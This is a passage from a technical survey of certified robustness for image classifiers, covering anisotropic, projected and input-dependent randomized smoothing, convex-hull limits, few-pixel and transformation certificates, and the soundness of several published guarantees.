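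However, equal noise of 0.25 in both directions also gives p = 0.954 and a radius of 0.42. In general, the largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius sΦ⁻¹(p), where s is the smallest standard deviation. The same formula gives the radius for equal noise of standard deviation s, with p measured under that noise. Stretching therefore enlarges the ball only if the extra noise in the other directions raises p.

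### Optimizing the ellipsoid

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) reports only this inner ball inside the ellipsoid. The ball's radius is min(σᵢ)Φ⁻¹(p), where min(σᵢ) is the smallest standard deviation of the noise. A small network takes each image and outputs a mean and a variance for the noise on every pixel. The largest radius at which 20% of test images were correctly classified and certified rose from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet.

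ANCER instead maximizes the volume of the ellipsoid for each input. Its axes stay aligned with the pixels, so there is one standard deviation per entry. The volume is proportional to the d-th power of the proxy radius,

R̃ = Φ⁻¹(p) · (σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σ_d)^(1/d),

which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. The search starts from the best equal-variance noise that an earlier method, by Alfarra and colleagues, finds for that input. It then takes 100 gradient steps, with 100 noisy copies per step. The optimization problem requires the ellipsoid to contain the ball that the earlier method certifies. The algorithm enforces this only loosely, by rewarding a long shortest axis and never letting a standard deviation fall below its starting value.

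The table shows results for networks trained with ordinary noise. Misclassified images count as zero in the averages. The ℓ1 rows use uniform noise, for which Eiras and colleagues define the proxy radius in the same way.

| Measurement | One noise level for all inputs | Equal variances, chosen per input | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
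| CIFAR-10, average ℓ2 radius | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, average proxy radius | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, average ℓ2 radius | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| ImageNet, average proxy radius | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, average ℓ1 radius | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, average ℓ1 proxy radius | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.51 |

The gain in ordinary ℓ2 radius is surprising, since stretching enlarges the inner ball only if the extra noise raises p. That could happen because these networks were trained on noisy images and may do worse when there is less noise than in training. Alternatively, the equal-variance search may have missed the best noise level for many images.

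*RANCER*, by Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, allows the axes to rotate. A full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has millions of entries to optimize, so RANCER takes the axes from the Hessian of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the input. It sets their lengths with the same volume search as ANCER. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from ANCER's 75% to 81% at ℓ2 radius 0.25 and from 43% to 48% at 0.5, and the average proxy radius grew by 0.08. ANCER's own paper reports 77% at radius 0.5, so these numbers are comparable only with each other. Certifying one image took 19.1 seconds, compared with 7.7 for ANCER.

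UCAN, the universal scheme of Hong and colleagues, sets the noise in one of three ways. The simplest is a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image than at the edges. Another learns one map of noise means and variances for a whole dataset. The most flexible runs a small network on each input to set its noise, as in the 2022 scheme.

The version of UCAN with a network per input has a reported certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. This is the "182.6%" improvement in the abstract. On ImageNet, the reported figures are 38% against 19% at radius 3.5, but at radius 1.5 UCAN is behind ANCER, with 53% against 58%. The CIFAR-10 comparison understates ANCER's accuracy because it uses ANCER's results for networks trained with MACER. At radius 1, ANCER's accuracy is 34% with those networks and 53% with its best network,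 compared with 77% for UCAN.

The versions with fixed noise gain much less. The learned map for the whole dataset improved the certified radius only modestly, although it increased the volume considerably. The fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the gain in radius therefore depends on letting the noise change with the input, which also puts the guarantee in doubt.

### Fitting the ellipsoid to the data

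In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) choose the shape from the training data rather than by optimizing the certificate. For each input, they find the 500 nearest training examples, compute their covariance, and use noise with that covariance multiplied by σ². The certified ellipsoid therefore extends furthest in the directions in which these neighbours differ most.

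The main test uses a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. At σ = 0.02, certified accuracy was 92% with the fitted noise and 93% with equal noise on all pixels. At σ = 1, it was 86% with the fitted noise and 45% with equal noise. The 45% is not very informative, because with that much noise the network almost always predicts "no smile". Certified accuracy here counts every image with a correct label and a lower bound on p above ½, however small the certified radius.

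At σ = 1, the equal noise has a typical length of 388 and the fitted noise only 60, so Niazi and colleagues added two comparisons with noise of matching length. Equal noise on all pixels reached 47%, and equal noise within the subspace spanned by the neighbours reached 82%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from confining the noise to that subspace. The remaining difference, between 82% and 86%, is four of the 100 test images.

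The certified ellipsoid lies in the same subspace, which has at most 500 dimensions, while the images have 150,528 numbers. Changing a single pixel, however slightly, almost always moves the image out of the subspace, so the certificate does not cover the change. The method also assumes that images close together in pixel space have similar content, which is more plausible for aligned faces than for photographs in general. A larger certified set is not always better, because some of the certified variations alter the smile, and a smile detector should sometimes change its prediction when the smile changes.

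### Projecting the input first

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also start from the main directions of variation in the data, but protect the other directions. They compute the k directions in which the training images vary most and write them as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix U. The classifier reduces an input x to the k numbers Uᵀx, adds Gaussian noise to them, rebuilds an image from the result and runs f on it.

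The result depends on x only through Uᵀx. A perturbation δ changes these numbers by Uᵀδ, so the ordinary certificate in k dimensions covers every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Any δ is the sum of a part in the span of U and a part perpendicular to it. The condition limits the length of the first part to R and does not restrict the second. The certified set is therefore a convex, unbounded tube, formed by extending a k-dimensional ball without limit in the remaining d − k dimensions. With d = 3 and k = 2, it is an infinite cylinder.

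The tube is also a limit of ellipsoids. Increasing the noise in a direction lengthens the ellipsoid in that direction, but normally it also lowers p. After the projection, noise perpendicular to U doesn't reach f, so we can make that noise arbitrarily strong without changing p.

The tube has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images, with brightness values shifted to run from −½ to ½. We can bound this volume by cutting the tube into slices, one for each point b of the k-dimensional ball. The slice at b consists of the points x + b + n inside the cube, where n is any vector perpendicular to U. The volume is the integral of the slices' (d − k)-dimensional volumes over all b.

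Among the points x + n, let y be the one whose largest absolute entry is smallest, and call that entry t. Moving from y to y + b changes no entry by more than ‖b‖, which is at most R. So every entry of y + b is at most t + R in size, and a smaller cube with side 1 − 2t − 2R and centre y + b fits inside the image cube. The slice passes through the centre of this smaller cube. A theorem that Vaaler proved in 1979 states that any m-dimensional flat section through the centre of a cube with side 1 has m-dimensional volume at least 1. Each slice therefore has volume at least (1 − 2t − 2R)^(d−k). Multiplying by the volume of the ball gives

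volume ≥ π^(k/2)/Γ(k/2 + 1) · R^k · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−k),

provided R is at most ½ − t. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.) A smaller radius is always valid too, and the bound is largest at k(1 − 2t)/(2d), so the algorithm uses this value whenever R exceeds it.

With k = 450 on CIFAR-10, the median certified volume for correctly classified images was at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing and 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ for ANCER. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that compress more easily, k = 150 gave a median volume of 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸, compared with 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ for ANCER.

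The projection removes a real weakness. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions in which the images hardly vary. These attacks succeeded about as often as ordinary ℓ∞ attacks when allowed to change each pixel about four times as much. Such perturbations have no effect on the projected classifier's output.

### What volume hides

A certified region's volume barely reflects how far the region extends in the direction an attacker would choose. For a certified ball in 3,072 dimensions, shrinking one axis to a hundredth of its length and lengthening the other 3,071 by 1% multiplies the volume by about 200 billion, but the largest ball that fits inside the new region has only a hundredth of the original radius.

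ANCER's ℓ1 results on ImageNet are a milder case, in which the average radius stayed at 0.73 while the proxy radius doubled to 1.51. For a photograph with these values, the volume would grow by about 47,700 orders of magnitude with no gain against an attacker limited by the ℓ1 norm. ANCER's search guards against shrinking the inner ball, whereas an objective based on volume alone would not.

In projected smoothing, the worst-case ℓ2 radius is R, because an attacker can move within the span of U. Pfrommer and colleagues found that this radius was similar to that of ordinary smoothing, so the extra 1,200 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 all come from the directions that the classifier discards. The volume bound also hardly reflects R. With k = 450, it never uses a radius above 0.073, so an image certified to a radius of 0.1 would get the same volume as one certified to 1. If R was large enough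 for the algorithm to replace it, the reported median corresponds to t ≈ 0.40 and a radius of about 0.015 in the bound.

Fitted noise has the opposite problem because its certified set has zero volume in pixel space, even where it extends far in directions that matter. Volume comparisons make sense between full-dimensional sets, and they should come with the shortest distance to each set's edge.

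### When the noise depends on the input

Every certificate in this section assumes that the noise distribution stays fixed as the input changes. If a method computes Σ from the input, the certificate at x applies to the classifier smoothed with Σ(x), but at x + δ the deployed system uses a different classifier, smoothed with Σ(x + δ).

In the two-ray example, smoothing with σ = 3 certified A to a radius of 1.92 around 0. If a rule sets σ = 3 at 0 and σ = 1 everywhere else, the system returns A at 0 but B at 0.1.

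An input-dependent mean is even riskier. Adding a fixed mean to the noise only replaces f with a shifted copy, so the certificate stays valid. But suppose a network classifies the image and then picks the mean that moves it to a standard picture of that class. Almost all noisy copies then get the same label, so p is close to 1 and the reported radius is near its maximum. Yet the label depends entirely on an ordinary unsmoothed network, which a tiny perturbation may fool. This is an extreme version of what Hong and Hong intend, which is for the mean to move inputs towards the centre of their class. Hong and colleagues observe that their network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise.

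The UCAN paper argues that its method is sound because the noise depends only on the clean input and stays fixed for all perturbations of it. The theorem is correct for that fixed noise, although the printed proof scales x along with the noise and needs a transformation centred on x. But a deployed system does not know the clean input, and UCAN's prediction algorithm computes the noise from whatever input it receives. The theorem does not cover that classifier, so the 65% certified accuracy at radius 2.25 is not a guarantee about the deployed system. Niazi et al. state explicitly that their guarantee keeps the covariance fixed at its value for x.

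ANCER and RANCER store each certified region and its label in a memory, an idea from Alfarra and colleagues. If a new input falls inside a stored region, it gets that region's label. Otherwise, the system certifies the input afresh. If the new region overlaps a stored region with a different label, the system shrinks the new region or abstains.

This makes all later answers consistent, but the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the two-ray example, if 0 arrives first, the system stores A for everything within 1.92, and 0.1 then gets A. If 0.1 arrives first, it gets B with a radius of 0.47, and 0 then gets B too. An attacker who submits a perturbed image before anyone submits the original can therefore set the label of both. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps on the test sets and almost no effect on the results, but this isn't evidence about attacks, because test images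 usually lie far apart and an attacker's image is deliberately close to the original.

The cost grows with every stored region. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use and suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated. Rotated ellipsoids are harder to compare than aligned ones. If Q and R are the matrices of two ellipsoids with centres q and r, the ellipsoids are disjoint exactly when

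1 − (r − q)ᵀ ( R⁻¹/(1 − t) + Q⁻¹/t )⁻¹ (r − q) < 0

for some t between 0 and 1. For two balls of radius 1 at distance D, the left side is 1 − D²t(1 − t), which can be negative only if D exceeds 2. With aligned axes the matrices are diagonal and easy to invert, but with rotated axes each comparison involves full 3,072 by 3,072 matrices. Rumezhak and colleagues also have to store the axes for every input, which is 9.4 million numbers per CIFAR-10 image.

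Pfrommer and colleagues object that when a classifier changes after each input, it is unclear what the certificate describes. They ran ANCER without its memory and treated the resulting volumes as an upper limit on what a sound version could achieve. Projected smoothing needs no memory because U and σ are the same for all inputs.

**Limiting how fast the noise changes.** *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) studies this remedy. According to Niazi and colleagues' summary of the result, a variance that depends on the input can break the guarantee unless it varies slowly. A short calculation shows that how slowly it must vary depends on the dimension.

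In d dimensions, the length of a Gaussian noise vector averages about σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 55.4σ, give or take 0.7σ. If a second input is almost identical to x but its noise is 5% wider, its noise vectors have a length of about 58.2σ. A base classifier that returns A within 56.8σ of x and B beyond that distance would then return A for 97.5% of the noisy samples of x, but for only about 3% of those of the second input.

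In general, widening the noise by a fraction Φ⁻¹(p)/√(2d) is enough to lower A's guaranteed probability to one half. With p = 0.9, this is 1.6% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.23% for a photograph with 150,528 values. After even these small changes, the certificate doesn't cover any perturbation. A rule that keeps changes in the noise below these limits can hardly adapt to individual images.

A rule for choosing σ can also keep it exactly constant around each input. If we can prove that the rule picks the same σ throughout a ball around x, the usual certificate holds within that ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves this by smoothing the network that picks σ. This requires a second round of sampling, and the final radius cannot exceed the radius within which σ is proven constant.

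### Quasi-concavity in the noise level

In *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, Kung and Chen also choose σ separately for each input. "Quasiconcave" in the title describes the certified radius as a function of σ at a fixed input. If the radius rises to a single peak and then falls as σ grows, a simple search finds the best σ. In earlier sections, quasiconcavity describes the guaranteed probability as a function of δ at a fixed noise distribution, and neither property implies the other.

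For example, let f be a classifier on the real line that returns A within 1 of the origin and farther than 10 from it, and B in between. At the input 0, σ = 0.5 certifies A to a radius of 0.85. With σ = 3 the smoothed classifier returns B, and with σ = 50 it returns A again, with a radius of about 53. A's certified radius therefore falls to zero and then rises again as σ grows, so it is not quasi-concave in σ, even though the certified set for each σ is an interval and so convex.

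## Can an arbitrary set of perturbations be certified this way?

Balls, ellipsoids and tubes are convex, but for many attacks the set S of possible perturbations is not. For example, an attacker might change any three pixels, or rotate the image by any angle up to 30 degrees. A convex certified set that contains S also contains the convex hull of S. So if the smoothed classifier changes its label anywhere in the hull, a certificate that always gives convex sets cannot cover all of S, even if the classifier is robust on all of S.

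This limit applies to every certificate that uses p alone with log-concave noise, and to the Gaussian certificate that adds the gradient. An image with two brightness values illustrates it. Let f return A if at least one value is below 0.4 and B otherwise, and smooth f with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05. The input is (0, 0), and the attacker may change either value, but not both, to anything between 0 and 1. The unchanged value is eight standard deviations below 0.4, so the smoothed classifier still returns A. But the convex hull of the allowed inputs contains (½, ½), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1). There f returns B with probability 0.95 under the noise, so the smoothed classifier returns B. No certificate with a convex certified set can therefore prove that this classifier is robust to changes in one value, however many noisy copies we use.

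### Changing a few pixels

If an attacker may change any one entry by any amount, the convex hull of the allowed perturbations is the whole space, because any perturbation (δ₁, …, δ_d) is the average of d perturbations that each change one entry, the first by dδ₁, the second by dδ₂, and so on.

Limiting brightness to the range from 0 to 1 makes the hull bounded. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes this hull exactly. Each entry gets a fraction, which is the distance its value has moved divided by the distance it could move in that direction. For example, raising a value from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a fraction of one half. If the attacker can change t entries, the hull consists of all images in the valid range whose fractions add up to at most t. For colour images, each pixel counts once, with the largest fraction among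 its three channels.

The images that meet this condition form a convex set that includes every image with at most t changed entries, so it contains their convex hull. To show that the hull is the whole set, take an extreme point of the set and suppose one of its fractions lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the fractions add up to less than t, we can move that entry slightly in either direction without leaving the set. If they add up to exactly t, another fraction must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, because t is a whole number, and we can raise either one slightly and lower the other by the same amount. In both cases the point is not extreme, a contradiction. Every fraction at an extreme point is therefore 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1. The attacker can produce each of these extreme points, and their convex hull is the whole set.

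The hull fills a share of the valid range equal to the probability that independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one per entry, sum to at most t. For t = 2, this is five sixths with three entries and about 4 in ten trillion with 20. Even so, the hull contains images that differ from the original in every entry. For t = 4, it also contains images in which eight entries have each moved halfway to a limit of the valid range.

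With Gaussian noise and p alone, covering the hull takes no larger radius than covering S, because the longest perturbation in the hull is always one of its corners. But the corners themselves can be too large to certify. Changing t values from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 size of √t, so at σ = 0.5 even one such change requires p above 0.977. Four changes require a radius of 2, but 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at this σ.

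### Verifying the hull without smoothing

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the hull to verify ordinary networks with bound propagation, which involves no random noise. Layer by layer, bound propagation finds linear functions of the input that lie below and above each unit's output, then computes their lowest and highest values over the allowed inputs. A linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over the set's hull, so replacing S with its hull does not loosen these bounds. But everything the method proves for S also holds throughout the hull, so it cannot take advantage of gaps in S.

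The minimum of the linear function over the hull is easy to compute. Each entry has a largest amount by which changing it alone could lower the function. The minimum is the value at x minus the t largest of these amounts. In the paper's example, the function is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, its value at x is 3.95, and the three amounts are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With t = 2, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. If all three entries can change, the minimum is −12.

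If we drop the limits on brightness and keep only the condition on the fractions, the set becomes a stretched ℓ1 ball. In high dimension, its volume is almost the same as the hull's. But an attacker could put the whole perturbation into one entry, which gives a minimum of 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. In experiments with t above 4, this larger set verified fewer cases than letting all the selected pixels change, so volume is again a poor guide to verification results.

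On its own, the hull method often fails even when the attacker can change only one pixel. It verified 94 of the 97 robust images for one MNIST network, but none of 94 for another. It also verified none of the robust images that an exact verifier had found for three other networks: 75 and 83 images for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, and 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. The label may change somewhere in the hull, or the linear functions may be too loose, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

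The method is more useful when we split S into pieces with smaller hulls. CoVerD, an exact verifier, chooses groups of pixels so that any t pixels appear together in at least one group. It verifies each group and divides those that fail. Checking every choice of four pixels in a 28 by 28 digit separately would take 15.6 billion runs, so large groups save a lot of work. CoVerD originally let all pixels in a group change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen let only t of them change and used the hull of the resulting images, so larger groups passed. On the hardest benchmarks, this made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast.

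Splitting S into pieces does not help a smoothing certificate computed at a single input, because all the pieces would have to fit in the same convex certified set.

### Replacing values at random

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, avoid the hull by using a different kind of noise. Each entry of the input takes one of K + 1 levels, so K = 255 for ordinary images. The noise keeps an entry with probability α and changes it to each of the other K levels with probability β = (1 − α)/K. The guarantee therefore depends only on how many entries the attacker changes, not on the size of each change.

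Suppose one entry differs. Its noisy version shows the original level with probability α before the attack and β after it. It shows the attacker's level with probability β before and α after. Every other level has probability β in both cases. The worst-case classifier therefore returns A on the original level first, then on the other levels, and on the attacker's level last. If p is between α and 1 − β, the probability of A after the attack is at least β + (p − α). This exceeds one half when

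p > ½ + α − β.

For the two-value classifier with α = 0.3, p is 0.821 at (0, 0), above the threshold of 0.797, so the certificate covers every change to one value. At (½, ½), rounded to the nearest level, the smoothed classifier returns B with probability 0.52. The certificate is still correct because it covers only the points that differ from (0, 0) in one entry, not their convex hull.

If r entries differ, the noise replaces all of them with probability (1 − α)ʳ, which hides the attack. The probability of A is therefore at least p − 1 + (1 − α)ʳ. With p = 0.99, this certifies three changed entries for α = 0.2 and six for α = 0.1, but α = 0.1 leaves the classifier only a tenth of the image. For an exact calculation, Lee and colleagues group the possible outcomes by how many entries differ from each of the two inputs. They use exact integers because the probabilities are too small for ordinary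 computer arithmetic. For ImageNet, this takes about four days for each α and r, but the results apply to every image and network.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 54% for one changed colour value, 34% for three and 18% for seven, compared with 37%, 23% and 14% for Gaussian noise. Each pixel has three colour values, so covering any change to one pixel requires a certificate for three changed values (r = 3).

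An experiment on black-and-white digits compares the two certificates on the same network. Adding Gaussian noise to a value of 0 or 1 and rounding the result back to 0 or 1 produces exactly this discrete noise. For four changed pixels, the discrete calculation gave a certified accuracy of 52% and the Gaussian one 12%. The Gaussian certificate is lower because it must also hold for classifiers that use the unrounded values, which this network never receives. The discrete certificate still underestimates robustness. For two changed pixels, it certified 77% of the digits, while an exhaustive search found that 93% were robust.

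Discrete noise gives no useful protection against small changes spread over the whole image. Brightening a photograph by one level out of 255 may be invisible, but it changes up to 150,528 values.

### Why rotations are hard to cover

The convex hull of an image's rotations contains averages of the rotated copies. For example, one image might be a black disc with one half painted white, and another the same disc with two opposite quarters painted white. In both images, white covers half of every ring around the centre, so averaging either image over a full turn gives the same uniform grey disc. A convex certified set that contains all rotations of either image must therefore contain this grey disc. A classifier gives the grey disc only one label, so if it labels the two images differently, at most one of them can have such a certificate.

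A rotation can also move an image farther than the certified radius. Turning the half-disc by 180 degrees swaps black and white everywhere on the disc. In a 224 by 224 colour image, this change has an ℓ2 norm of 344, about 90 times the largest radius that σ = 1 and 100,000 copies can certify. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates for ℓp balls are unlikely to cover rotations and translations, and worry that users may take the word "guarantee" to mean protection against such attacks.

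### Adding noise to the transformation

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the parameter of a transformation where possible. Gaussian blur is the simplest case. If we measure its strength by the squared radius, blurring by a and then by b is the same as blurring once by a + b. The smoothed classifier blurs copies of the image by different random strengths and takes a vote. If an attacker has already blurred the image by a, every strength in the vote increases by a.

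Smoothing over blur strength is ordinary randomized smoothing on a line, with the blur strength in place of the image. If the noise is log-concave, the certified strengths form an interval. In image space, this interval corresponds to a curve from the sharp image to the blurred one, and the certificate need not cover the straight segments between points on the curve.

Blur strengths cannot be negative, so exponential noise is a natural choice. With mean m, the Neyman–Pearson calculation certifies every strength below

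−m log( 2(1 − p) ),

the same expression as for Laplace noise on one entry. For m = 10 and p = 0.99, this is 39. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of images against all blurs up to strength 36.

Blur also lacks the symmetry that lets an ℓ2 certificate for an altered image cover the original. A blur certificate computed for a received image covers only further blurring. To extend it to the sharper original, we have to account for blur strengths between 0 and a, which we can't reproduce from the received image. In the worst case, the classifier returns B at all of these strengths, so the probability of A at the original is p·exp(−a/m). This exceeds one half only if a is below m log(2p), which is 6.8 in the same example.

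Changing brightness and contrast turns x into eᵏ(x + b), so the effect of b depends on k and the two effects do not simply add. If k and b have Gaussian noise with standard deviations σ and τ, the region given by the published condition can be non-convex even in parameter space. For σ = 0.4, a top-class probability of p = 0.99 and a runner-up probability of 0.01, the region extends to b = 2.33τ at k = 0 and to 0.80τ at k = 0.6. Convexity would require it to reach at least the average, 1.56τ, at k = 0.3, but it reaches only 1.54τ. Using natural parameters therefore does not guarantee convexity. The earlier proof also requires that a perturbation only shift the noise.

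### A chain of balls for rotation

Angles do not add exactly for digital images. Turning an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30, because software interpolates between pixels after each turn. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore add ordinary Gaussian noise to the pixels. They rotate the image to many sampled angles, certify an ℓ2 ball around each result, and prove that every angle in between gives an image inside one of the balls. The same smoothed classifier assigns the same label throughout all the balls, so their union is certified. The union contains the rotated images but need not contain blends of them.

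The proof has to bound the distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. Between each pair of neighbouring angles, the method measures this distance on a finer grid and bounds how fast the squared distance can change between grid points. This requires rotating the image but not running the network. For CIFAR-10, with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer points between neighbours, the calculation took less than two seconds, not counting the votes at the sampled angles.

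For rotations up to 30 degrees either way, certified accuracy was 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. For scaling by up to 30%, the figures were 58.8% and 26.4%. On ImageNet, the noise used for rotation lowered accuracy on unrotated images to 46%, compared with 74% for an undefended network. The undefended network still classified 37% of images correctly under the strongest rotation attacks in the experiment, although that figure is not a guarantee.

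Some transformations have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate them. It encodes the image and the transformation's parameter separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum into an image. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameter and σ₂ to the sum. When the parameter's code is linear, the certified radius in parameter space is

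R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / (2M), with M² = 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂².

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. D is the largest mismatch between how the parameter changes the encoded output image and how it changes its own code. If D is zero, R is the usual Gaussian radius for σ₁. Noise inside the network therefore compensates for transformations whose parameters do not add, but a larger D reduces the radius.

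On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 45% of images against pixelation, 45% against zoom blur and 25% against defocus blur, at the strengths they tested. For rotations up to 10 degrees, they certified 65.6%, less than the 70.6% TSS certified. They prove that if the imitation differs from the real transformation by less than ε, the radius shrinks by at most a fraction proportional to ε. But ε must bound the error at every parameter value, which testing on samples cannot establish.

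All these guarantees hold only if the attacker stays within the modelled family. Noise on the blur strength certifies a curve of images, and changing one pixel almost always moves the image off it. The balls in the rotation method leave some room for other changes. On ImageNet, 26.6% of images were certified against rotations up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes up to 20% and any further perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.05. Rotations produced by physically turning the camera, or by software with a different interpolation rule, are covered only if their difference from the modelled rotation fits within that room. The rotation method also blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, so the classifier cannot use the corners of the image.

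### Discarding invalid noisy copies

Sometimes only certain inputs are valid, and a system discards noisy copies that fall outside the valid set K. Khilji and colleagues prove that if K is convex, the usual formula remains correct when applied to shares of the remaining copies. The valid range of brightness is a box, which is convex, so discarding copies outside it is safe. However, discarding is rarely practical, because noise pushes a black value below zero half the time. An image with 100 black values would keep at most one copy in 10³⁰. Clipping each value to the valid range keeps every copy and is always safe, since we can treat a fixed step after the noise as part of f.

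With a non-convex K, the usual formula can fail, as in the one-dimensional example from the first section. There, the base classifier's confidence in the second label at a point u is 9ᵘ/(1 + 9ᵘ). The system keeps a copy only if the confidence in either label exceeds 0.9, which happens when u is below −1 or above 1. With σ = 1 and the input at −0.1, the relevant probabilities are:

- Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 that a copy lands below −1 and gets the first label;
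- Φ(−1.1) = 0.136 that a copy lands above 1 and gets the second label.

The first label therefore has 0.184/0.320 = 57.6% of the remaining copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But the vote is tied at 0 by symmetry, so the label changes at a distance of only 0.10. The formula fails because moving the input changes both the number of votes for a label and the number of copies that remain.

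The repair is to use each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. These shares are ordinary Gaussian probabilities, so the two-class formula of Cohen and colleagues applies to them:

½( Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ) = ½( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.10.

This is exactly the distance to the tie. The classifier stays the same, since dividing both shares by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

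Khilji and colleagues also prove that the labels' shares of the remaining copies alone cannot guarantee any positive radius when K is arbitrary. Suppose we keep only the points below −T or above T, and move the input towards 0 as T grows so that the first label always has 90% of the remaining copies. At T = 3, the input is about 0.33 from the point where the labels tie, but the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28. As T increases, the distance shrinks towards zero while the formula still gives 1.28. The failure becomes severe when few copies remain, and at T = 3 only 0.4% remain.

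The problem also occurs in released software. Khilji and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose filter keeps about half of the noisy copies. At radius 0.5, 60% of images counted as correct and certified under the unsound formula, compared with 32% under the repaired one. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they confirmed that 12 changed label inside the claimed radius. Smoothing without the filter certified 39%, so the filter gave no benefit at this radius.

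A different repair still uses the shares of the remaining copies, but requires a proof that, wherever the noise is centred, the copies remaining in K vary no more in any direction than the original noise. Two thin parallel slabs can meet this condition even though their union is not convex. With such a filter, this certificate covered 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the certificate that uses the shares of all copies. Smoothing without the filter again did better, covering 948.

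### A test for a new set of perturbations

Suppose an attacker can place a sticker of any design on any 5 by 5 pixel block of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. We can ask four questions about this set of perturbations.

**Is it convex?** No, because averaging two images with stickers in different places gives an image with two half-transparent stickers.

For Gaussian noise and p alone, we need to check only the longest perturbation, even though the sticker has 48,400 possible positions and up to 2⁷⁵ extreme designs at each. A sticker changes 75 values, so its ℓ2 size can reach √75, or about 8.7. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies requires σ of at least 2.3, which would hide most of the photograph.

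A certificate with a convex certified set can cover all the allowed images only if their convex hull contains no image that the smoothed classifier labels differently. We can test this by running the classifier on a few blends of allowed images. One clear change of label rules out every such certificate, but finding none doesn't prove that one exists. Here the blends contain many faint stickers, or a veil over the whole image that is too weak to see, so the hull is probably less of an obstacle than the length of the perturbations.

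**Is there a natural parameter space?** Adding noise to the position is not enough, because the position has only two parameters and the design has 75 more. Replacing values at random doesn't help either, since by the simple bound above, certifying 75 changed values would require replacing more than 99% of the image.

But the changed values are all close together, and we can choose the noise to exploit this. Let f take as input only a 20 by 20 window at a random position, wrapping around at the edges, with the rest of the image blanked out. A 5 by 5 sticker overlaps 24² = 576 of the 50,176 possible windows, or 1.15%. It can change at most that share of the votes, so any p above 0.512 certifies the label against every 5 by 5 sticker. Levine and Feizi used this idea in 2020 to build a defence against such patches.
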